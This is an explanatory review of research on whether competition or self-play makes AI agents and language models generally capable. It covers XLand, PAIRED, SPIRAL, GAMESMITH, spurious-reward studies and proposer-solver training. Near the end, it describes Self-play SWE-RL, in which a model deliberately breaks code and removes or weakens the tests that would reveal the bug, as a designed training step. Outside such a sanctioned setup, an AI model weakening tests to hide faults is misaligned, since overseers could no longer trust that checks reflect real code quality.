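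The training combined several kinds of variety. Indoor games took place in a newly generated maze each time, and outdoor games on one of about 1,000 landscapes. Thirty agents learned at once, playing with and against others of similar strength. Each agent also had its own internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged. Population-based training tuned these rewards too, occasionally raising or lowering one by 20%. Early on, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large. Later it shrank, and the reward for tagging an opponent doubled.

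On maps that neither side had seen, two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than two experienced human players. Two professional games testers practised against a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only 25% of games on random maps. They did learn to win consistently on one unchanging map by sketching the agents' usual routes and avoiding them.

Jaderberg and colleagues started from plain self-play and added the parts one by one to see what each contributed. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned nothing, even though its opponent was always exactly as strong. The result came too late to show which of thousands of actions had mattered. With the game's standard points as rewards, the self-play agent learned to play, but it stopped improving before it reached the level of strong humans.

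A second test used "fetch", the same game without opponents, in which two teammates simply collect flags.

| Training | Flags per match at fetch |
|---|---|
| Capture the Flag, self-play with standard points | 9 |
| Capture the Flag, population with standard points | 14 |
| Capture the Flag, population with evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works at two speeds | 37 |
| Fetch only, with the two-speed network | 44 |

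Replacing self-play with a population added five flags, but that step introduced both varied players and selection among them. Evolved rewards added nine flags and the better network added fourteen. The agents trained only on fetch did best at it, as expected. The full Capture the Flag agents came within 16% of them without having practised fetch, so they kept most of their skill at finding and carrying flags when there were no opponents. The ablations don't show how much the random maps contributed, because every version trained on them. In hide-and-seek, removing the random walls had cut the arms race short.

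### XLand's many games

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind built XLand, a simulated 3D space in which a program generates both the landscape and the rules of each game (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021).

The program builds a world by fitting together floor tiles and ramps, then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs over it. A nine-by-nine world has more than 10^16 possible layouts. A separate process created layouts that are hard to navigate by starting from an open room and changing it gradually while a lone agent learned to find an object. The process kept a new world if the agent succeeded in at least 1 but fewer than 50 of 100 attempts.

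Each player in a game has a goal made from simple conditions: being near something, seeing it, holding it, or an object resting on a floor of a certain colour. A goal can join conditions with "and", "or" and "not", as in "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". A game lasts 900 time steps, and a player earns one point for each step in which its goal is met. Players know their own goals but not each other's. The conditions can be combined to make more than 10^37 different two-player games.

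Stooke and colleagues measured how competitive a game is by going through the possible combinations of its conditions:

competitiveness = (combinations that reward some players but not all) / (combinations that reward at least one player)

Hide-and-seek scores 1 because exactly one player is rewarded at any moment. A game in which both players have the same goal scores 0. But the measure can make a game look more competitive than it is. Suppose one player wants to hold a yellow sphere and the other wants to be near a yellow pyramid. Each goal can be met or unmet, which gives four combinations. Three of them reward somebody, and two of those reward only one player, so the game scores 2/3 even though neither player has much reason to interfere with the other.

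The test set had 1,678 pairings of a world and a game, none of which appeared in training. Stooke and colleagues spread the games evenly over levels of competitiveness, from full cooperation to full conflict. Every game was for two or three players. However, the agent played each pairing with seven different co-players, one of which never moved, so it was practically alone in a seventh of the 11,746 test tasks.

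### How XLand chose tasks and opponents

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so XLand filtered them. Before training on a task, the agent played it ten times, and so did a control that acted at random. The task had to pass three tests:

1. The agent does not already score highly on it.
2. The agent usually does better than the control.
3. The control does badly.

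Under one possible set of thresholds, a task would pass only if the agent never scored above 450, the agent beat the control by at least two points in all ten attempts, and the control averaged below five. Population-based training adjusted the thresholds as the agents improved.

Training ran for five generations. In the first two, the agent was rewarded for reaching its goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again, which taught it to explore. The last three generations trained on the real goals. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. That earlier agent also joined the pool of co-players.

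That pool began with one player that stood still and another that moved at random, and by the fifth generation it had gained only four trained agents. All of them were frozen, so nothing in the agent's environment was learning within a generation. The rivalry came only from adding a new player between generations, as in response oracles.

After two generations, the agent scored points on 91% of the test tasks, and the final agent did so on 95%. The remaining 5% were impossible even for a person, such as making an unwilling opponent hold an object. The final agent's median score was 112% of what the best mixture of reference agents achieved. It also played versions of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag that people had designed and kept out of training. It failed some other hand-made tasks, including one that required several ramps and one that required leading another player to a particular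 floor.

XLand's agent could also reuse its skills. On a selection of the hand-made tasks, it reached 39% of the maximum score without practice and 77% after 30 minutes of training, while an agent trained from scratch for 30 minutes reached 9%. Earlier training helped XLand's agent far more than it helped OpenAI's hide-and-seek players on their transfer tests, although XLand's tasks were closer to what its agent had trained on.

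The ablations suggest that the choice of tasks was the main reason for the agent's broad ability. Removing population-based training lowered the best agent's score by about 20%, and a simpler network lowered it by about another 30%. Drawing tasks at random instead of filtering them lowered it by about 65%. The random tasks came from the same enormous range, so variety alone was not enough, and the agent also needed tasks it was ready to learn from.

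Rivals may still have contributed to the agent's broad ability. In later generations the filter selected more competitive games and stronger opponents, although it wasn't designed to select for either. The agent also improved most, relative to the reference agents, on competitive games. Competitive games may therefore have been a good source of suitably hard problems. Testing whether they were necessary would require training the same agent on equally varied tasks without co-players, which none of the ablations did.

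In XLand, practice at many different games also made agents better competitors, the reverse of the transfer Sutskever hoped for. Stooke and colleagues had 13 saved versions of the final agent play hide-and-seek against one another in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, though they had never trained on the game or against each other.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team came closer to removing the co-players. Its agent, AdA, trained in a new version of XLand with hidden rules, such as that two objects turn into a third when they touch. AdA got several attempts at each task and had to discover the rules by experiment. The main version trained alone, on tasks selected to suit its current ability, and adapted to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people did. A multi-agent version, trained on cooperative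 tasks, learned to divide work between two players. AdA's main results are good evidence that an agent can learn to adapt broadly without an opponent.

### Rivals that design the task

An opponent can also make training harder by choosing the task instead of playing. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), Wang, Lehman and colleagues evolved obstacle courses together with two-legged walkers, one for each course. The program regularly made new courses by adding features such as stumps, gaps and rougher ground to existing ones. It kept new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers, and favored those unlike earlier courses. It occasionally tested each walker on the other courses and replaced a course's walker if another did better.

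POET's walkers completed courses that walkers trained directly on those courses could not, because they brought useful habits from other courses. But the courses weren't rewarded for defeating the walkers, so the process was closer to an adaptive syllabus than to a contest. POET also produced specialists, each trained for its own course, so even a great variety of tasks doesn't guarantee a general agent, because a single learner has to train on many of them.

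Dennis, Jaques and colleagues made the designer a real opponent in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). A designer rewarded simply for the learner's failures would soon produce impossible tasks. Their method, PAIRED, therefore uses two learners, a protagonist and an antagonist, and rewards the designer for the gap between their scores, which they call regret:

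regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The antagonist and the designer are both rewarded for widening the gap, while the protagonist tries to close it. Suppose the designer can build three mazes.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal behind a long detour | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

PAIRED rewards its designer for regret, the gap between the antagonist's score and the protagonist's. The designer therefore builds detours that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist hasn't yet learned, whereas a designer rewarded only for the protagonist's failure would wall in the goal. Once the protagonist masters detours, the regret disappears and the designer has to find another weakness. Agents trained this way could solve complicated new mazes that agents trained on random mazes or against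 a purely hostile designer could not.

PAIRED provides some of the best evidence that rivalry can produce broader skill, but a later result weakens that evidence. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), Jiang, Dennis and colleagues generated mazes at random, estimated the agent's regret on each, and trained the agent only on those with high estimates. It did better on unfamiliar mazes than agents trained with PAIRED. The useful part seems to have been the regret score, which is high on tasks that are solvable but not yet solved. A simple filter can apply that score without a designer that learns to create tasks.

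### Training alone on millions of physics puzzles

*Kinetix* (2025), by Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, goes further and removes rivals altogether. Its tasks are two-dimensional arrangements of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The agent must make a green shape touch a blue one but not a red one. The same goal can require walking, driving, throwing or balancing, depending on how the parts are connected.

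A program generated tens of millions of such tasks, and a single agent trained on them. The researchers chose tasks using the expression p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a task. This favours tasks the agent solves about half the time, so it got well-matched challenges without an opponent. AlphaStar had used the same expression to choose opponents for struggling agents.

The Kinetix agent solved hand-designed tasks it had never seen. With further training on a particular task, it usually did much better than an agent trained from scratch, and it learned some tasks on which the other agent failed completely. Kinetix therefore shows that varied tasks and adaptive difficulty alone can produce reusable skill, though only within one kind of simulated physics.

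### Language models

Language models are the largest counterexample to the idea that broad ability requires rivals. One model can translate a contract, find a bug, prove a theorem and explain a medical test, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate network for each of three board games. Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a large collection of text. The text doesn't change in response to the model, and no opponent benefits when the model guesses wrong.

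Language models had much of their breadth before any reinforcement learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text. Given a few examples in its instructions, it could translate, answer questions and add two-digit numbers. Developers later added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mostly with a single agent. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, and a checker compares the answer with a known one or runs tests on the code. Like a scripted opponent, the checker does not adapt as the model improves.

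The newest work on this stage tries to improve generality by adding environments, which are simulated settings with their own tools, data and rules, such as a database that the model can query. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) separates three things that people often lump together as "more training": more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and more sets of rules. It argues that agents need to train under more sets of rules to cope with unfamiliar settings.

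*Agent-World* (2026) reports the clearest gains from adding training environments. A model's average on four tool-use tests rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with 1,978, and its score on a web search test rose from 7% to 47%. Scores rose most steeply between 10 and 500 environments and more slowly after that.

Results don't depend only on the number of environments and tasks used in training. *EnvFactory* (2026) used 85 environments whose workings its developers had checked, and it scored higher on a standard test of tool use than rival systems that had many more environments and tasks. Its scores also rose as the number of environments increased from 50 to 75 to 85. The last increase brought a smaller gain, which the paper attributes to overlap between environments. But that increase added only ten environments, compared with 25 in the first, so a smaller gain was likely anyway.

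Variety can also matter more than the amount of data. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared two copies of a small model. One trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, and the other trained on 20,000 artificial problems divided among four kinds of task, such as working out a program's input from its output. The second copy did better on mathematics tests, which neither had trained for. However, the two sets of problems differed in origin as well as variety, so variety may not be the only cause.

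Adding environments usually adds tasks too, so it is hard to tell whether the environments themselves caused an improvement. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the number of training examples fixed and raised the number of game families from 4 to 23. This raised a small model's average on 13 reasoning tests from 59.1% to 63.5%. Every game was zero-sum, so rivalry stayed constant while variety grew.

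All these studies started from models already pretrained on large amounts of text. They show that varied environments extend a language model's abilities, but Kinetix and XLand are better evidence of how variety affects a network trained from scratch.

### Rivalry in the training text

A defender of competition can reply that language models learned from the results of human rivalry. People wrote a lot of the models' training text while trying to win something, such as a lawsuit, an election, a scientific dispute or a customer.

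A learner can benefit from contests it took no part in. Imitating human players made AlphaStar much stronger than training without human data did, and those players had become good at StarCraft by playing each other.

But training on records of a contest doesn't make a learner broad. Ju and colleagues trained Go networks on human games, which are almost purely a product of rivalry, and the networks could play only Go. Ordinary text differs from those game records mainly in that it covers nearly everything people do. It includes recipes, repair manuals, love letters and lecture notes, and people wrote much of it to teach or help each other. If a learner trained on this text benefits from human competition, it also benefits from human cooperation and solitary problem-solving.

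The reply also leaves out the practical part of the original claim, since Leibo and colleagues and Sutskever expected AI systems to gain breadth from competing during their own training. If past human rivalry is enough, developers have no particular reason to add new rivals. A partial test would be to train two models on equal amounts of text, one with debates, lawsuits and game records removed and the other with the same amount removed at random. If the first model were much narrower, that would support the reply, although the rest of the text would still carry some influence of past rivalry.

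The case for rivals is stronger when a model must go beyond what people have written. It then needs new problems of about the right difficulty with checkable answers. Games supply these, and a model can play them against itself.

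## Does playing games against itself improve a language model's general reasoning?

Since 2025 several groups have trained small language models by having them play simple text games against themselves. The models' scores on mathematics and science tests rose by up to about ten percentage points, although the games teach hardly any mathematics and no science. But the largest gains occurred in models that probably had much of the ability already, and training without an opponent produced gains of about the same size.

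An earlier project, SPAG (2024), trained a model on a single word game, Adversarial Taboo, in which one player tries to make the other say a secret word. SPAG collected batches of play before learning from them, while the model in the newer systems learns continuously as it plays.

### One model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three games: tic-tac-toe; Kuhn poker, which deals each player one card from a three-card deck; and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources that they value differently.

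One model plays both sides. At each turn, the prompt describes the state of the game and which player the model is. The model writes out some reasoning and then a move, the game engine carries out the move, and the same model takes the other seat. At the end, the winning seat receives +1 and the losing seat −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. The learning algorithm then changes the network's weights in the direction

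Σ (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | s, p),

averaged over many games. Here π(y | s, p) is the probability that the model writes response y in situation s when it sits in seat p. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would make this response more likely. The sum runs over every turn taken from that seat, R is the seat's result, and b is a baseline, the result that the seat usually gets in that game.

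Each seat needs its own baseline because moving first is often an advantage. By the end of SPIRAL's training, the model in the first seat won 62.4% of games. If a game has that win rate and no draws, the first seat's average result is 0.624 − 0.376 = 0.248, and the second seat's is −0.248.

| Seat | R − b after a win | R − b after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.752 | −1.248 |
| Second | +1.248 | −0.752 |

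A win from the harder seat therefore counts about 1.7 times as much as a win from the easier one. Without baselines, the average update over infinitely many games would be the same, but in any one batch the algorithm would mostly reinforce whatever the model wrote when it moved first. A single baseline for both seats wouldn't help, because the two seats' results always add up to zero.

SPIRAL's baselines are running averages that keep 95% of the old value and add 5% of the latest result. They have to keep updating because the advantage of playing first or second changes during training. Before training, the second player won 57.3% of games, perhaps because the first player often lost immediately by making an illegal move.

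When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) saw no such collapse in a similar system, but removing the baselines cut their poker-trained model's average score across both seats of a larger poker game from 63 to 29. Removing them made little difference to a model trained on a cooperative game, in which both seats do about equally well.

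### Three small games and eight benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested their models on six sets of mathematics problems, a set of graduate-level science questions and a broad test of academic subjects. For comparison, they had copies of the same models imitate 25,000 winning games by Qwen3-32B, a larger model that had played against itself. (Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.)

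| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play beat imitation on all five models, and doubling the number of games to imitate didn't close the gap. When Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three random seeds, the average for Qwen3-4B-Base varied by only about half a point. Self-play also prepared this model better for harder versions of the same games, such as tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Its average win rate was 36% after self-play, 18% after imitation and 11% before training.

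The gains were much larger for the three base models, which are trained mainly to continue text, than for the two models already trained to follow instructions or reason step by step. A base model may be able to solve a problem but fail to give a usable answer. The average game lasted 1.7 moves early in training and 9.6 at the end. Across six games, three of them unfamiliar, self-play raised a base model's average win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 18.7% to 59.5%. An instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without self-play. Much of what the base model learned may therefore have been how to take part in a game.

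To look for more specific skills, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in games and mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. This is consistent with reasoning patterns from the games carrying over to mathematics, but a model trained on mathematics might also learn to split problems into cases.

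Another experiment, using poker alone, tested whether the opponent had to improve. Qwen3-4B-Base started with a score of 34.0%. Its score rose to 43.4% through self-play, but fell to 33.4% after training against a fixed Gemini model and to 29.6% against a fixed Mistral model. Gemini was far too strong at first for Qwen to learn much from it. Qwen won no games against it at step 16 and 62.5% by step 384. In self-play, Qwen won between 50% and 52% of games against its own recent versions throughout training.

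This is good evidence that a well-matched opponent helps, but a series of saved opponents of increasing strength might have worked just as well. Training on poker alone produced nearly all of the gain, and adding the other two games raised the average by only 1.1 points.

### Cooperative games work too

If competition mattered most, cooperative games should help less. Yuan and colleagues took Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason step by step, and trained one copy on each of three games. Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker are competitive, while the third, a small version of Hanabi, is cooperative. Hanabi players see each other's cards but not their own, and score as a team by giving hints. The researchers also trained a copy on all three games.

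They then tested each copy on seven mathematics and question-answering benchmarks in three settings: answering alone, debating another copy, and working in a cooperating team.

| Training game | Alone | In debate | In a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 72.5% | 79.1% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4% | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.1% | 73.7% | 81.5% |
| All three | 62.8% | 76.0% | 82.2% |

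Training on Hanabi, a cooperative game, helped about as much as training on the competitive games. The model trained on Hanabi did worst of the three in debate and tied for best in the team setting, so models may partly learn the style of interaction they practise. But the differences are small, and some of the benchmarks have only a few dozen questions.

The improvement in models working alone is even weaker evidence of better reasoning. Training on all three games raised the average score by 2.1 points, but by only about 0.4 points without AQUA, a multiple-choice algebra test on which the score rose from 39.8% to 52.0%. The untrained model scored 80.7% on AQUA in debate, so its low score when working alone probably reflects a problem with giving answers in the expected form.

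The gains in debates and teams were larger, at 3.5 and 3.0 points. Yuan and colleagues examined the debate failures on a set of science questions and found that the trained model less often ignored the other debater's arguments or strayed from the task. That skill is useful for a model that works with others, but it is narrower than better general reasoning.

The comparison with fixed opponents again favoured self-play. A model trained against an expert tic-tac-toe program became better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play model but worse at Connect Four. One trained against an expert poker program scored exactly zero at all five other games. This suggests that it could no longer produce valid moves, so the poker comparison is weaker evidence about strategy than it looks.

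### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

A model can win at poker with a rule such as "King beats Queen", which is useless elsewhere. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in SPIRAL's games. One grade, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the reasoning uses general methods such as listing cases. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the reasoning deepens and adapts over the game. The system replaces R − b with

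(R − b) · φ + 0.2 · ψ.

Suppose R − b is 0.75 after a win. The best grades raise the total to 0.95, so training strongly reinforces the winning play. The worst grades lower it to −0.2, so training makes the same play less likely even though it won.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, this doubled the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 10% to 20%, a gain of about three of the 30 questions. The score on a coding test rose by about ten points, to 78%. However, GPT-4's grades are a form of teaching, so the results show what self-play can do with a stronger model's guidance.

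Feng and colleagues also ran SPIRAL's official code and got much worse results than Liu and colleagues had reported. On problems from the 2023 AMC, another contest, the SPIRAL model scored 45%, while the untrained model scored 50%. Liu and colleagues had measured a rise from 42% to 62%. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the SPIRAL model scored about 71% in the rerun, compared with 78% in the original. The AMC set has only 40 questions, so the five-point drop amounts to two questions and could easily be chance. But the rerun casts some doubt on how reliably other groups can reproduce SPIRAL's gains.

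### How much comes from the teacher?

*GAMESMITH*, cited earlier on the number of game families, also gives the clearest breakdown of where the gains come from. Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to write new zero-sum games inside fixed templates. In one card game, the hand with the higher middle card wins, and in one board game, whoever completes a line loses. A second model wrote its own version of each game from the rules, and the researchers kept only the games whose two versions always agreed. Including the three SPIRAL games, they had 29 families.

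In the first stage of training, Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and a smaller model learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. In the second stage, the smaller model played against itself. Li and colleagues averaged its scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects and positions. They also tried several alternatives to the first stage, with these results for Qwen3-4B-Base.

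| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitating the teacher's moves without its reasoning | 28.8% |
| Imitating the teacher on the three SPIRAL games | 60.6% |
| Imitating the teacher on problems that aren't games | 60.8% |
| Imitating the teacher on all the games | 62.5% |
| The same, then self-play with SPIRAL's baselines | 62.7% |
| The same, then self-play with new baselines | 64.9% |

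The full procedure raised the score by 19.4 points, of which 17.0 came from imitating the teacher and 2.4 from self-play. Most of the gain from imitation didn't depend on games, because imitating the same teacher's solutions to logic, spatial and mathematics problems raised the score by 15.3 points. Those solutions required problems with known answers, whereas a game engine can score any number of new games by itself.

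The model trained to imitate only the teacher's moves did much worse than the untrained one because it learned to answer immediately, putting its answer at the very start of 99.9% of its responses. The useful part of the teacher's games was therefore the written reasoning.

Self-play's contribution also depended heavily on the baselines. SPIRAL keeps a separate average for each seat in each version of a game, which becomes unreliable when there are hundreds of versions and the model rarely plays the same one twice. Li and colleagues instead play each chosen version five times. The baseline for each play gives equal weight to the average of the other four and a prediction based on similar games. This change raised the gain from self-play from 0.2 points to 2.4.

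The split in gains between imitating the teacher and self-play partly reflects their order. Both probably teach a base model to reason at length before answering, so whichever comes first accounts for that gain. In SPIRAL, self-play started directly from the base model and added 10.5 points on a different set of tests. Li and colleagues report no self-play run without the imitation stage, so their results show only how much self-play adds after a good teacher.

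Results on the other models were mixed.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play | Imitating non-game problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 70.3% | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% | 61.8% |

Self-play added 2.4 and 2.8 points to the two Qwen models' scores but only 0.9 and 0.3 to the other two. Mistral-Nemo did better by imitating solutions to ordinary problems than through games and self-play together. Li and colleagues took the self-play scores from selected points in training but the imitation scores from the end, which may slightly favour self-play and could easily explain the smallest gains. However, Qwen3-4B-Base scored above its starting point at every check.

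Self-play didn't make the model much better at games, either. Li and colleagues tested it on 54 versions of the games that it hadn't trained on. It played best-of-three series against an instruction-tuned Qwen model and won 39.7% of them after imitation and 42.5% after self-play.

Models that train on only the three SPIRAL games can also run out of things to learn from self-play. For the four models, the share of games ending in a draw rose from around 10% to between 25% and 31%, as expected once both sides play tic-tac-toe well. With the larger set of games, it stayed at about 15% or less.

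### Would random rewards have worked as well?

A rising benchmark score doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an earlier Qwen model specialised in mathematics, on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training.

| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH500 |
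|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Particular incorrect answers | 24.1 points |
| Responses chosen at random | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the incorrect and random rewards, or got worse. The Qwen model also gained far less on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model. Rewards that ignored the correct answers changed its score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards worked clearly better.

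Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to the learning algorithm's limit on how far one update can change the probability of a word. This limit biases the updates towards whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run. It got 60.9% of its answers right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random or incorrect rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to more than 90%.

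Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, calls the question open. The model may instead have already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this alternative by tracing how such training activates memorised answers inside the network.

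*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how concentrated the model's choices are. The model's starting state also seems to matter a great deal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training two versions of an OLMo model on the same responses with the same random rewards. The results differed, so lucky rewards for good answers can't be the whole explanation.

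This is a serious objection to the self-play results, because most of them come from Qwen models and from tests older than those models. SPIRAL and *GAMESMITH* both use a limit on updates like the one Shao and colleagues blame. The pattern across models also fits the objection. Self-play raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 2.0 points and that of Octothinker, a Llama model with extra training on mathematics, by 8.0. The two models also differ in instruction tuning, so the extra mathematics training may not explain the whole gap. Still, games may mostly bring out mathematical ability the models already have.

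Still, not every reward improved these models. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against an opponent that moved at random, the model collapsed, although they point out that the resulting rewards resembled spurious ones. Training with real results but without separate baselines also collapsed. The quality of the learning signal clearly matters, at least for avoiding damage.

A more direct test would keep self-play unchanged but pick the winner of each game at random. If the model still improved as much at mathematics, the improvement would not have come from learning to win. None of these self-play studies appears to report this control. It would be most informative if run on several model families and with tests written after the models were trained.

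### Mathematics practice without an opponent

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with ordinary single-agent training. For the latter, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 12,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and tested it on the same eight benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Self-play on three games | 44.5% |
| Mathematics problems | 46.0% |
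| Self-play, then mathematics | 46.5% |
| Mathematics, then self-play | 47.9% |

Playing three simple games against itself brought the model within 1.5 points of one that had practised mathematics, even though six of the eight tests were in mathematics. This is probably the most impressive result for self-play on language models. It also shows that a gain of this size doesn't require an opponent, since the model that practised mathematics didn't have one.

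Adding self-play after training on mathematics raised the score by 1.9 points, but the combined run had an extra stage of training. Liu and colleagues don't say that they gave the methods equal computation, and they didn't compare the combination with a longer run on mathematics or with mathematics followed by single-player puzzles. Single-player games can also help, as in an earlier project they mention, where a model improved at mathematics by training on single-player visual games.

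A language model can benefit from other programs' self-play without playing against itself. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained search programs similar to AlphaZero on board games. They turned the programs' searches into written explanations that compared the best move with an alternative and gave the opponent's likely reply. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate these explanations raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 24.1% to 36.6%. The size of the gain varied between models.

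Self-play used far more computation than imitation for a much smaller gain. In *GAMESMITH*, an average self-play run took about 760 hours of processor time on specialised chips, roughly thirty times the 23 or so hours for an average imitation run, though the imitation figure apparently excludes the teacher's games. None of these studies used the same 760 hours to train the imitating model on more mathematics or logic problems with checkable answers, so the 2.4-point gain from self-play could reflect extra practice more than the presence of a rival.

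## Can a language model improve by setting its own problems?

In SPIRAL and similar projects, people or a stronger model supplied the games. A model can also write its own training problems, so that nobody has to keep supplying new ones. Small models trained this way have gained several percentage points on tests of mathematics and programming, often about as much as models trained on problems from people. But without an outside check on the problems, the gains have reversed after a few rounds. The experiments also provide little evidence that competition caused the gains.

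### Rewarding problems of the right difficulty

In proposer-solver training, a language model writes problems as the proposer and attempts each one several times as the solver. The solver earns points for correct answers, but the proposer's reward is harder to design. As in maze design, rewarding the proposer every time the solver fails would lead to impossible problems. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown also made this point, in remarks reported by the investment firm Amplify Partners.

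*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a simple alternative. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts at a problem, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, except that an impossible problem (s = 0) earns nothing. A problem solved half the time therefore earns 0.5, and a trivial one (s = 1) earns 0.

Three other projects rewarded the proposer differently. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) began with a true zero-sum game, in which the proposer earned −s on the same scale. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 1 − 2|s − ½|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had a model insert bugs into software and then repair them. Its proposer earned 1 − 1.8s, or −0.8 if the solver always or never succeeded.

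| Proposer's reward at a success rate of | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum rule | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | −0.8 | 0.82 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

Only under the zero-sum rule is an impossible problem the proposer's best choice.

The idea predates these models. In 2017, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced asymmetric self-play, in which one policy acted in a small simulated world and a second had to repeat or undo what the first had done. The first policy received more reward the longer the second took relative to the first. In 2021, OpenAI applied the idea to a simulated robot arm. One policy rearranged objects on a table, and the other had to recreate the arrangement. Every task was possible because the first policy had just done it. A language model, however, can easily write a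 problem that has no solution, so proposer-solver training needs another way to tell whether a problem makes sense and what its answer is.

### When a computer can check the answer

Absolute Zero uses the programming language Python for this. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several examples. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice.

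Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score in mathematics and coding from 39.8% to 46.8%, and raised the score of a version specialised in code from 40.2% to 50.4%. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although every training problem was about code. Larger models gained more.

In two comparisons where both methods started from the same model, training on curated problems did slightly better than Absolute Zero. From ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, training on 57,000 curated problems gave 48.6%, compared with Absolute Zero's 46.8%. From Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 20.5% and 19.2%. Zhao and colleagues stress that their best 7B model outscored the best comparable model trained on curated problems by 1.8 points, but those two models started from different versions of Qwen. The comparison models came from other projects with their own training settings, so none of these comparisons is a test at equal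 computation.

Self-play SWE-RL comes closer to one. Its training works as follows.

1. The model explores a real software project, works out how to run its tests, and breaks the code, for example by deleting parts of several files.
2. It removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug.
3. The system runs the original tests to confirm that the bug is real and that every changed file contributes to it.
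4. The same model, working in a fresh copy, sees which tests the code must pass and tries to repair it.
5. Some failed repairs become new bugs for the solver.

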